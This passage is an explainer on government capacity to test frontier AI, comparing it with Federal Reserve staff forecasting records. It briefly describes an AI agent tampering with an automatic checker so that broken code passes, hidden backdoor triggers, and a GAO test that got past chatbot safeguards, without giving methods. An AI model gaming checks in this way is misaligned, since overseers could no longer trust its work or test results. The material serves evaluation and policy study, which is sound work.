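# Should Governments Build Their Own Technical Capacity to Evaluate Frontier AI?

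## What does it mean for a government to evaluate frontier AI itself?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. Developers evaluate their own models before release and publish some of the results, and since 2023 governments have done some of this testing too. The UK was the first, with what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

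A government can learn about a model by reading the developer's report, paying someone to check that report, or testing the model with its own staff. The last option is the most expensive, and whether it is worth the cost depends partly on what the tests are and how much work in-house evaluation includes.

### What the tests measure

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. The AI Security Institute, for instance, compared the hacking skills of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous hacking skill in today's best closed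 model may therefore be free to download in about half a year, though the lag could be quite different for other skills, such as those in biology.

Behaviour evaluations look at what a model does when it has a choice. Take an AI agent whose job is to repair a program, with an automatic checker to grade the repair. The agent can fix the program, or it can tamper with the checker so that a broken program passes. An evaluator puts the agent in that position many times and counts how often it cheats. The US government's testing centre has published research on this problem, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists backdoors among the things the centre looks for in foreign models. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model act maliciously on a particular cue. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement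 agency in the US Commerce Department.)

Safeguard evaluations test whether the protections around a model hold when someone attacks them. Developers train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what that training misses. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that federal investigators had defeated these protections on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained detailed plans for attacks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit arm of the US Congress, so this was a government test, though by an office that ordinarily does audits.

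The GAO's finding shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much the chatbots added to what the investigators could have put together from a library and a search engine. Measuring that addition, which evaluators call "uplift", requires a capability test with a comparison group working without the model. The methods for this are still unsettled, and NIST is taking public comment until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift evaluations.

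### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A model's test score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and expert time that an evaluator uses to bring out the most the model can do. Suppose a model solves three of ten hacking tasks when an evaluator simply types in each question. The same model may solve seven if the evaluator gives it a command line, twenty attempts at each task and a prompt that a professional hacker has refined for a week.

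A model's capability is the highest score it could reach under any setup that anyone could try. An evaluator can report only the highest score from the setups actually tried, so the reported score is a lower bound. The model's capability may equal that score or be far above it, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that estimated in 2026 the cost of an adequate American testing centre, makes the same point about budgets. Performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software and tools around a model, so finding a model's highest capability requires testing it in many setups. Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, because it may fail a question that was badly written or succeed by brute force.

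A model's test score is a lower bound on its ability only if its successes are genuine. A model that saw the test questions during training, or that cheated, can score above its real ability. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new NIST programme that grades models on data exclusive to the programme.

Tests establish only the minimum a model can do. One genuine success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous skill, but to show that it lacks the skill, an evaluator has to argue that nobody with more time, money or ingenuity would have got further. Safeguard tests have the same limit, since a week of failed attacks does not rule out success within a month. A poorly funded evaluator will therefore tend to produce reassuring results, and ministers who take those results at face value get false assurance.

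### Who can do the testing

The developer is the obvious candidate to evaluate a frontier model because its staff know how they trained it, can test unreleased versions, and control the computers it runs on. Third-party evaluators, such as METR in the US and Apollo Research in the UK, are private organisations, commercial or non-profit, that test models they did not build. Many of their tests happen because a developer invited the evaluator or paid for the work. Those tests count as industry-run evaluation, like the developer's own, because the company decides whether they take place.

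The state can also test models itself, though it still depends partly on developers. The government employs AISI's staff and the institute chooses its own research questions, but, like METR, it relies on agreements with companies for early access to new models. The state can fully control its in-house capacity, meaning the staff, tools, computing power and secure facilities to design, run and interpret evaluations without relying on the developer's account.

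### A ladder of public capacity

Governments can have more or less of this capacity, and it helps to think of four rungs.

At the lowest level, officials read what companies report. This costs almost nothing, but it limits the government to the questions the company chose to ask. US policy in autumn 2026 was close to this level on one important matter. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

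At the next level of involvement, the government commissions tests from others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for assessing models' hacking skills in the United States. Research centres that already work under federal contract, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models, and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers, which removes one source of bias. The government still needs some expertise to specify the test and notice when the contractor has done it badly.

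The next level is repeating tests that others have designed. The government needs engineers, computing power and access to the model, but it can borrow the questions and much of the software. AISI gives away an evaluation framework called Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Repeating tests catches errors and exaggeration. IFP thinks industry already does general capability testing well, but still wants the US centre to rerun some of those tests as an independent check.

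At the highest level, public staff design and run the tests themselves. Some questions require this because the relevant knowledge is secret or because no company has a commercial reason to investigate them. Testing whether a model helps with a nuclear or chemical weapon requires people who know how such weapons work, and IFP expects the US centre to build those tests with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Design is also the more expensive part. IFP estimates that a fully equipped centre would spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million on running evaluations and monitoring the field. It expects finished tests to last for many years without major changes. That looks optimistic for capability tests, because once every new model gets full marks, a test can no longer distinguish a worrying model from an ordinary one.

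A single institute can evaluate some aspects of a model more directly than others. It might design its own hacking tests, repeat a company's biology tests, and only read the company's own reports on the model's behaviour.

### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The UK founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put the institute's share of the multi-year June 2025 budget settlement at £240 million. The Chancellor added £120 million on 24 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) ties the new money to testing AI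 systems and developing technical standards.

The Commerce Department set up the American centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mandate towards national security and foreign models. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its title, and its official abbreviation is CAISSI. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* records three agreements added in May 2026.

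Figures for CAISI's budget depend on what is counted. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, gives $10 million for the year, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. IFP counts about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The President requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. ABC News puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. It reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

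CAISI leads only the unclassified American tests. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies involved.

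The European Union took a different route. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, exists to enforce the AI Act of 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides the UK, including Japan, that have set up AISI-like bodies.

| Body | Founded | Budget | Staff | Powers over developers | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | £240m (June 2025 settlement, several years); a further £120m (October 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (October 2026) | None to compel access | Testing frontier models; research on risks and remedies |
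| CAISI (US) | 2023 | $10m appropriated (fiscal 2026); $27m requested (fiscal 2027) | "Tiny", according to ABC News (November 2026) | None; voluntary agreements | Unclassified tests of security risks; assessments of foreign models |
| NSA (US) | 1952; model-testing role since June 2026 | Classified | Classified | None; voluntary framework | Classified tests of hacking skills |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | – | Over 125 in all roles (2025) | Can demand information and access, and impose fines, under the AI Act | Enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models |
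| AISI (Japan) | February 2024 | – | – | None | Evaluation methods and guidance |

The budgets are hard to compare directly because the British sums cover several years and the American ones a single year, but the gap is wide by any measure. IFP calculates that if the US spent the same share of its government budget on evaluation as the UK does, it would spend $850 million a year.

### Capacity and authority

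In-house capacity is the ability to find out what a model can do, and authority is the legal power to act on the findings by demanding access or by delaying or forbidding a release. A government may have either without the other. In the table, governments with more money and staff do not consistently have greater powers.

The UK has technical capacity but hardly any authority. AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, but it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The European Commission's emphasis is on authority. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model and, in serious cases, require the provider to restrict it or take it off the market. The Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models, so in law it could use all of these powers without any testers of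 its own. A country could go further and require a licence for every release, but if officials granted licences based on company reports alone, it would have a great deal of authority while depending entirely on developers for its facts.

Older fields of safety regulation often combine testing with regulation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards for carmakers. The American government has so far kept testing and regulation separate in AI, and the June 2026 order explicitly states that its testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

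A government body that tests AI models can influence what happens even if it cannot compel anyone to act. A company may fix a flaw the body finds, and a government can decline to buy a model that does badly. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation when federal agencies procure AI. But such a body can offer only information, so the case for building one depends on whether public staff, running their own tests, learn things about frontier models that a government could not learn as well from company reports or hired evaluators. Whether the state should also be able to stop a release is a separate question, and someone could support public testing but not that power, or the reverse.

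## Did central bank staff forecast better than private forecasters, and why?

Governments have been testing frontier AI only since 2023, which is too short a time to show whether public staff can keep up with private experts. Central banks have a much longer record. Economists at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, have forecast inflation and growth since the 1960s, and banks and consulting firms have done the same for paying clients. Government statisticians later publish the actual figures, so anyone can check both sets of forecasts against the same data.

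The Fed's staff were clearly better than private forecasters at predicting inflation until about 1990. Their lead then narrowed, and economists still disagree about why the staff had that lead.

### The forecasters

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates and meets about every six weeks. Before each meeting, staff at the Fed's Board of Governors in Washington write a forecast of the economy, usually for the next five or six quarters. For decades they put it in a briefing book called the Greenbook, which is now part of a larger document, the Tealbook.

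*The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process* (Sims 2002) draws on interviews with staff at the Fed and three European central banks about how they produce their forecasts. At the Fed, a group of about four starts by setting figures for overall growth and interest rates. Specialists in particular sectors then forecast their own variables, often with small models of their own. Staff run the specialists' figures through the Fed's main model of the economy, which has about forty equations, to see where the two differ, and revise the figures repeatedly until they settle on a forecast. Policymakers take no part in these meetings.

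The private forecasts mostly come from two surveys. The Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. It collects private analysts' forecasts each quarter for up to four quarters ahead. Blue Chip Economic Indicators surveys about 50 banks, corporations and consulting firms at the start of each month, and its forecasts of inflation and real growth are available from 1980. Researchers normally use the median forecast from each survey, which is hard to beat because individual forecasters' errors partly cancel out.

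The Fed keeps its staff forecasts confidential for five years, so private forecasters cannot copy them. If the staff know something useful that private forecasters do not, comparing the two sets of forecasts should reveal it.

### How the encompassing test works

The obvious way to compare forecasters is by the size of their errors. Economists usually report the root mean square error, a kind of average miss in which large misses count for more. But an organisation that can already buy private forecasts has a narrower question, which is whether its own staff would add anything to them. For that, economists use an encompassing test, a regression of the outcome on both forecasts at once:

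outcome = a + b₁ × staff forecast + b₂ × private forecast + error

The regression finds the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that would have predicted past outcomes best. A well-informed reader should have given the staff forecast a weight of b₁ and the private forecast a weight of b₂. If either weight is zero, that forecast adds nothing to the other.

The numbers in this example are invented. They show four quarters of inflation forecasts, in percent, with two versions of what happened next.

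| Quarter | Staff forecast | Private forecast | Outcome in a calm economy | Outcome in a turbulent economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 4 |

In the calm economy, the staff forecasts are off by 0.2 points each quarter and the private forecasts by about one point. The regression gives a weight of exactly 1 to the staff forecast and 0 to the private one. Someone who knows that the staff forecast 3% for the first quarter should still expect 3% after learning that the private forecast was 4%.

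In the turbulent economy, the weights are still exactly 1 on the staff forecast and 0 on the private one, but the staff no longer look impressive. They miss by two points every quarter, and the private forecasters come closer in two quarters out of four. The root mean square errors are 2.0 for the staff and 2.2 for the private forecasters. Most of the error now comes from shocks that nobody foresaw. The private forecast still adds nothing, because it differs from the staff forecast only by noise.

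When two forecasts are very similar, a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in weights. Sims points out that the real forecasts resemble each other more closely than they resemble actual inflation, so weights of 1 and 0 do not mean that the staff were much more accurate.

Weights can also be above 1 or below 0. With a weight of 1.5 on the staff forecast and −0.5 on the private one, the best prediction for the first quarter is 2.5%, and the staff forecast lies between that and the private forecast.

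### The staff's lead up to 1991

The best-known comparison is Romer and Romer (2000), *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*. The figures here are from the working-paper version, Romer and Romer (1996), *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*. They compared Federal Reserve staff forecasts from November 1965 to December 1991 with surveys and with forecasts from Data Resources, Inc. (DRI), a commercial forecasting firm. They measured inflation by the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces.

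Their regression is a slightly simpler form of the encompassing test:

outcome − private forecast = a + b × (staff forecast − private forecast) + error

The left side is the private forecaster's error. If b is 1, inflation came out, on average, as far from the private forecast as the staff had predicted it would. Moving the private forecast to the right side turns this into the earlier equation, with a weight of b on the staff and 1 − b on the private forecast. The estimates of b were:

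| Quarters ahead | Against Blue Chip | Against DRI | Against the Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.64 | – |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1.43 | – |
| 7 | – | 1.53 | – |

Every estimate except the 0.16 is statistically distinguishable from zero. At horizons of two quarters or more, a reader with both forecasts would have done best to ignore the private one almost entirely.

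A single episode might have produced this result. In the early 1980s, under chairman Paul Volcker, the Fed brought inflation down sharply, and its staff predicted the fall while private forecasters did not. When Romer and Romer dropped October 1979 to December 1984 from the sample, the estimated weight on the staff forecast stayed around one. They also tested whether the staff forecast added anything for a client who already had several private forecasts. It added essentially nothing for the current quarter, but its weight was about 0.7 one quarter ahead and close to one after that.

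The staff forecasts of real GDP, the economy's total output, also contained information that private forecasters lacked. But the weights on the staff forecasts were much more erratic, and some were well below one, so private forecasts of growth were still useful.

### Later tests

Studies with other periods and methods mostly agree that the staff had a real lead on inflation and little or none on output.

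*Forecasting Inflation and Growth* (Gavin and Mandal, 2000) compares staff and Blue Chip forecasts made each February and July from 1983 to 1994, for periods of six to eighteen months. The staff's root mean square error for inflation was 0.65 percentage points, against 0.92 for Blue Chip. Blue Chip did slightly better on output growth, with an error of 0.94 against the staff's 1.05.

Sims compared Fed staff forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters over 1979–95. Four quarters ahead, the staff's inflation error was 1.16 points against the survey's 1.54, a gap too large to attribute to chance. A regression combining the two forecasts gave a weight of 1.26 to the staff and −0.49 to the survey. For output growth, the errors were nearly the same, at 3.02 and 3.12. The staff's inflation forecasts were also only slightly better than those of the Fed's own computer model, which had an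 error of 1.24. Sims calculated that confirming a gap that small would have taken 243 quarters of data, and only 68 were available.

Stekler and Joutz (2000), by contrast, found no significant difference between the Fed's forecasts and either the private survey or simple statistical models that extrapolate a series from its own past. Like the private forecasters, the Fed's staff made errors at turning points before recessions. This contradicts the earlier findings less than it seems to, because unforeseeable shocks, as in the turbulent economy above, can make the staff's errors look much like everyone else's even if the staff forecast contains all the useful information.

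*Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) posed a harder challenge. It compared several forecasts, including the Fed's, with the naive prediction that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the last year. None of the forecasts beat the naive prediction over the previous 15 years, and they did no better than a coin toss at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

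Sims traced this result to the choice of period. Atkeson and Ohanian used 1984–99, when inflation hardly moved, so last year's figure was an excellent guess for the next year's. With 1979–83 included, the naive forecast did substantially worse than any of the others. This supports the staff's record in the early 1980s, but it also implies that in calm years their forecasts added little to a simple rule anyone could apply.

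D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, then reran the Romers' test with ten more years of data. ("Great Moderation" is economists' name for the calm that began in the mid-1980s.) For inflation, measured against the Survey of Professional Forecasters, they estimated these weights:

| Quarters ahead | Staff, 1974–91 | Private, 1974–91 | Staff, 1992–2001 | Private, 1992–2001 |
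|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.03 | −0.07 | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.18 | −0.13 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.57 | −0.53 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The staff kept their advantage for the current quarter and, with less certainty, the two after it. Three or four quarters ahead, the horizons that matter most for setting interest rates, neither the staff forecast nor the private one has a statistically significant weight after 1991. The staff did worse on output growth. At every horizon beyond the current quarter, their forecasts were less accurate than predicting that growth would equal its historical average, and the difference was significant four quarters ahead.

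The later sample has only forty quarters, so its weights are imprecise, and a weight that is not statistically significant does not prove that the staff had nothing to add. The staff's inflation errors were still smaller than the private survey's. By D'Agostino and Whelan's figures, the root mean square error one year ahead was about 0.84 points for the staff and 1.05 for the survey in 1992–2001, compared with roughly 1.6 and 2.0 before. Gamber and Smith (2009), in *Are the Fed's inflation forecasts still superior to the private sector's?*, compared the Fed with both private surveys and also found that its inflation errors were still significantly smaller, but that the gap had narrowed considerably since the mid-1980s, especially after 1994.

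The staff seem to have been considerably better than the private sector at forecasting inflation into the early 1990s and somewhat better afterwards, mainly when looking a few months ahead. Their output forecasts were about as good as the private sector's, and at times worse.

### Where the lead came from

Romer and Romer thought early access to data almost certainly did not explain the Fed staff's advantage. The Fed receives inflation and unemployment figures at most a few days before the public, and its staff usually finish their forecasts well before the Survey of Professional Forecasters and DRI finish theirs. The staff still did better when the Romers compared private forecasts with the staff forecast from the month before, which gave the private forecasters more recent data. Early data should also help most in forecasting the current quarter, but that is where the staff's lead on inflation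 was smallest. The Romers allowed a possible exception for current output, which the staff may have estimated well because the Fed compiles the monthly index of industrial production itself.

The Fed also supervises banks and gives them confidential ratings, so it may notice trouble in lending before anyone else. In the late 1990s, the economists Peek, Rosengren and Tootell found that these ratings could improve forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Access to companies' confidential records can therefore help a public forecaster. But the ratings could have improved the Fed staff's own forecasts too, so the staff were not making full use of them, which makes supervisory data a weak explanation for their lead over private forecasters.

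One possible reason Fed staff forecast better is that they work alongside the people who set interest rates and may have a better idea of what they will do. The Romers gave two reasons to doubt that this mattered much. First, interest rates take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation, but the staff already forecast inflation better than private forecasters one or two quarters ahead. Second, if the staff predicted higher inflation than private forecasters because they knew the committee was about to cut rates, those higher forecasts should have come before cuts, but they tended to come before increases. When the Fed raised its interest rate target by one percentage point, the staff's inflation forecast for the coming year was typically about a quarter of a point above the private one.

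Sims took this explanation more seriously. He used a standard set of equations that predict five economic variables, including inflation and interest rates, from the recent values of all five. Adding the staff's inflation forecast improved the predictions, with odds of about 5 to 2 in its favour, so the staff evidently knew something that was not in the published figures. When he also gave the equations the actual interest rate for the next quarter, the staff forecast became redundant, with odds of about 10 to 1 for leaving it out. The staff's extra knowledge may therefore have been largely about where interest rates were heading.

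The test is inconclusive because the FOMC sets rates partly in response to the staff forecast, so next quarter's interest rate reflects the staff's information whether or not the staff knew the committee's plans. Sims called the idea an interesting hypothesis that his results supported but did not prove. Giving the equations next quarter's inflation figure instead of the interest rate also made the staff forecast mostly redundant, though the odds were only 4 to 1.

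Romer and Romer thought the most likely explanation for the Fed's lead was that its staff were better at processing and interpreting information that everyone had, since the Fed spent far more on forecasting than even the largest commercial firms. They inferred this from the failure of the other explanations and did not measure it directly. D'Agostino and Whelan pointed out that the Fed still had a large, specialised staff after 1991 but lost most of its lead at longer horizons. Staff size may explain the lead that remained, but something else must have contributed to the decline.

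The forecasters told Sims that they had a more accurate picture of the economy's current state, because they followed a large amount of scattered data and knew how the statistical agencies would turn it into official figures. None of them claimed a deeper understanding of how the economy works. Several thought that their judgement helped only for the current and next quarters, and that the computer model could forecast later quarters more reliably.

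D'Agostino and Whelan describe the same kind of work. Two public releases supply most of the data behind the GDP deflator, so the Fed has no secret source for it. Its price forecasters build their estimates in great detail and track one-off events such as a change in a state's sales tax or a discount on new cars. The paper discloses that Whelan had been on that team.

Estimating current inflation more accurately can improve forecasts of next year's inflation if inflation is persistent, meaning that a high quarter tends to be followed by more high quarters. D'Agostino and Whelan estimated that in 1974–91 about 84% of any deviation in inflation carried over from one quarter to the next. At that rate, about half of it remains after four quarters (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50), so staff who correctly see that inflation is unusually high today also have a useful guide to next year. In 1992–2001 only 32% carried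 over each quarter, which leaves about 1% after four quarters. If the staff's skill lay mainly in estimating current inflation, this change alone could have erased much of their lead in year-ahead forecasts.

This account fits the later record well but the earlier one less well. In the Romers' test, the staff's forecasts from before 1992 got the most weight several quarters ahead and the least for the current quarter. In Sims's figures, the Survey of Professional Forecasters had smaller errors for the current quarter, 0.80 against the staff's 0.96. This may be partly because the survey goes out near the end of the second month of the quarter, somewhat later than the staff forecast used for comparison. It is hard to explain the staff's lead five or six quarters ahead by a good starting point alone, so some knowledge of the Fed's intentions, or better analysis, probably played a part too.

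### Why the lead shrank

Calmer inflation is the best-supported explanation for the narrowing gap between staff and private forecasts. As inflation became steadier, both the predictable and unpredictable parts of its movements shrank. D'Agostino and Whelan found that the staff and private forecasts together explained 65% of the variation in inflation one year ahead in 1974–91, but only 10% in 1992–2001. With so little predictable variation, even the best forecaster can have only a small lead. Gamber and Smith also attribute the narrowing to the loss of predictable movement.

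The Fed also became more open. In February 1994 it began announcing changes in interest rates, which outsiders had previously had to infer from the markets. It later published an explicit target for its main interest rate and added statements about its view of the economy. By then it had also convinced most people that it would keep inflation low. Before the 1990s, Fed economists had a better idea than Wall Street economists of how much inflation the committee would tolerate. After that, both could assume that it would aim for about 2%.

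The Fed staff's lead over private forecasters narrowed most after 1994. This fits the Fed's new openness, but inflation had also stabilized by then, and the available tests cannot separate the two causes. To the extent that openness was responsible, the lead shrank because the Fed shared more of what it knew, not because its staff got worse at forecasting. That presumably helped everyone who relies on private forecasts.

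There is less evidence that private forecasters became more skilled. Their absolute errors fell, but so did everyone's. A fairer check, using D'Agostino and Whelan's data, is to compare the private survey with the naive forecast that inflation will stay at last year's rate. The survey's mean squared error one year ahead was 62% of the naive forecast's in 1974–91 and 118% in 1992–2001. Private forecasters caught up with the Fed even though they did worse relative to the naive forecast. The Fed's staff also did worse on this measure, going from 38% to 76%.

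A test in quiet years can easily show no benefit from expert staff, even if they would be very useful in a crisis. The staff were furthest ahead of private forecasters in the 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation was changing fast and policymakers most needed to predict it. An evaluation based only on the 1990s might well have led someone to close the forecasting department.

### Does the Fed have private information at all?

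Much of the later debate is about the meaning of "information" in the Romers' title. By their definition, the Fed has private information if its forecasts contain something useful that private-sector forecasts lack, even if staff found it by analysing public data more carefully.

Romer and Romer also looked at how private forecasters react to the Fed. In textbook theory, a rise in interest rates should lower expected inflation. They found that after a one-point rise in the Fed's target, commercial forecasters typically raised their inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Their explanation was that forecasters took the rise as a sign that the Fed had seen bad news about inflation. Economists later called this the "Fed information effect".

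Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, offer a simpler account, in which the Fed and private forecasters respond to the same public news. When a strong employment report comes out, for example, the Fed raises interest rates and private forecasters revise their forecasts, so it looks as if the forecasters learned something from the Fed. Once Bauer and Swanson accounted for public economic news, little of the apparent effect was left. Their survey of the Blue Chip forecasters also supported this explanation.

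The Romers had anticipated this problem. They controlled for changes in the staff's forecast between the two private forecasts and, in a separate check, for the monthly employment figures. Bauer and Swanson's evidence is more thorough and covers more recent decades, so the "information effect" now looks small at best. Their evidence weakens the encompassing tests much less, because those tests rely on whether the staff forecasts predicted inflation, not on how anyone reacted to the Fed. The staff could have forecast better in 1980 even if private forecasters learned little from the Fed's decisions.

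The two findings are consistent if the staff's advantage came mostly from hard work on public data. Such an advantage depends on continued effort, and outsiders can match it if they are willing to pay for the same work.

### Policymakers against their own staff

FOMC members also make forecasts. They have seen the staff forecast, have about two more weeks of data when they finalise their own numbers, and talk to businesses and bankers around the country. *The FOMC versus the Staff* (Romer and Romer, 2007) used the encompassing test on forecasts from 1979 to 2001 to see whether these advantages helped.

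The best combination of the two forecasts put a weight of 1.10 on the staff's and −0.10 on the committee's for inflation, and 0.97 and −0.03 for unemployment. Anyone who had the staff forecast could therefore have ignored the committee's. Since members could have copied the staff's numbers, their changes must on average have made the forecasts of these two variables worse. Gavin and Mandal found the same order for inflation in 1983–94, with errors of 0.65 points for the staff, 0.80 for the committee and 0.92 for Blue Chip.

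For growth, by contrast, the weights over the whole period were 0.25 on the staff and 0.63 on the committee, both too imprecise to mean much. When the Romers split the sample at 1991, the committee's forecasts added nothing before the split and had a weight of 1.74 after it, while the staff's weight turned negative. This matches D'Agostino and Whelan's finding that the staff's growth forecasts became less accurate relative to private forecasts. The committee had good reason to question the staff's growth forecasts in the 1990s.

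The Romers also asked whether the committee acted on its own forecasts. When its inflation forecast was one percentage point above the staff's, it tended to set interest rates about 0.3 percentage points higher than its usual response to the staff forecast would imply. That estimate is only marginally significant, so they read the transcripts of three meetings where the forecasts were far apart. In July 1979 and February 1991, members openly disagreed with the staff and set policy accordingly. In February 1982, they mostly argued about the money supply. The evidence that policymakers' adjustments led to mistakes is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence that the adjustments made the inflation forecasts worse.

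### Other central banks and the recent record

Most of this evidence comes from one institution. Sims found the same mix of sector specialists and a central model at the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank. But the ECB did not publish its staff forecasts at the time of Sims's interviews, so outsiders had no long record to test.

Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2021) later obtained confidential ECB data for *The bias and efficiency of the ECB inflation projections*. They found that the staff's forecasts were unbiased on average but leaned towards the bank's target, being too high when inflation was below it and too low when inflation was above it. This suggests a weakness that a private forecaster might not share, since a central bank has an interest in believing that its policy will work. The finding does not show whether the ECB's staff beat private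 forecasters.

The surge in inflation after the pandemic would be a good test of the idea that expert staff are most useful in turbulent times. That test cannot yet be run for the Fed because its staff forecasts from 2022, when US inflation reached its highest level in about forty years, are still confidential under the five-year rule.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the Bank's request and published the results in April 2024. The Bank's errors had grown sharply after the pandemic and the rise in energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Other central banks and outside forecasters had done about as badly, so the Bank had no lead over the private sector.

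The review was harsher about how staff did the work. Bernanke found that they used out-of-date software and that the Bank had put too little into maintaining its models and tools. Routine tasks took up time that economists could have spent on analysis. The Bank's main economic model had serious shortcomings, which staff worked around with a patchwork of other models and adjustments. Replacing the software was among his most urgent recommendations.

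The Bank of England let its economists' tools decay, even though the economists were highly trained and had an important job to do. A commercial forecaster with decaying tools might have lost clients, but the Bank's policymakers had no other supplier. The problem became public only after inflation had gone badly wrong and the Bank had asked an outsider to investigate.

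## Does the central bank comparison carry over to AI?

Anyone who cites the Fed's record as a reason to build public AI institutes is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. The Fed's staff forecast at least as well as private experts.
2. They did so because the Fed had many skilled forecasters and data that outsiders lacked.
3. A public AI institute could have similar staff and similarly privileged data.
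4. Evaluating an AI model is enough like forecasting inflation for the same resources to bring the same success.
5. A public AI institute could therefore match or beat industry's own evaluations.

The claim about the Fed's record is sound for inflation but weaker for output, where the staff only matched other forecasters and sometimes did worse. The steps from that record to AI are less secure.

### Did privileged data help the Fed?

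The best evidence about privileged data comes from the confidential CAMEL ratings that examiners give US banks, which run from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail). In *Using Bank Supervisory Data to Improve Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Peek, Rosengren and Tootell tested whether knowing the share of all bank assets held by banks rated 5 would have improved three leading private forecasts between 1978 and 1996. It would have improved all three. When the share was high, unemployment tended to be higher than forecast and inflation lower.

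The effect was large enough to matter. Suppose private forecasters expect unemployment to stay at 5.5% for the next year, and banks rated 5 hold 2.5% of bank assets, a share near the top of the range for that period. The regression then predicts unemployment of almost 6%.

However, *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?* (1999), by the same economists, found that the Fed's own forecasters were not making full use of the ratings. The earlier work had judged the ratings on the same years it used to fit the equations. *Are banking supervisory data useful for macroeconomic forecasts?* (Feldman, Kim and colleagues, 2002) applied a harder test by fitting equations to one period and predicting another. On this test, the ratings no longer improved inflation forecasts, and they improved unemployment forecasts only in some periods.

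Privileged data therefore explains little of the Fed's record, and the skill and effort that Romer and Romer credited probably explain more. For an AI institute, this suggests that access to company records is worth much less without people who know how to use them.

### Could an AI institute have the same advantages?

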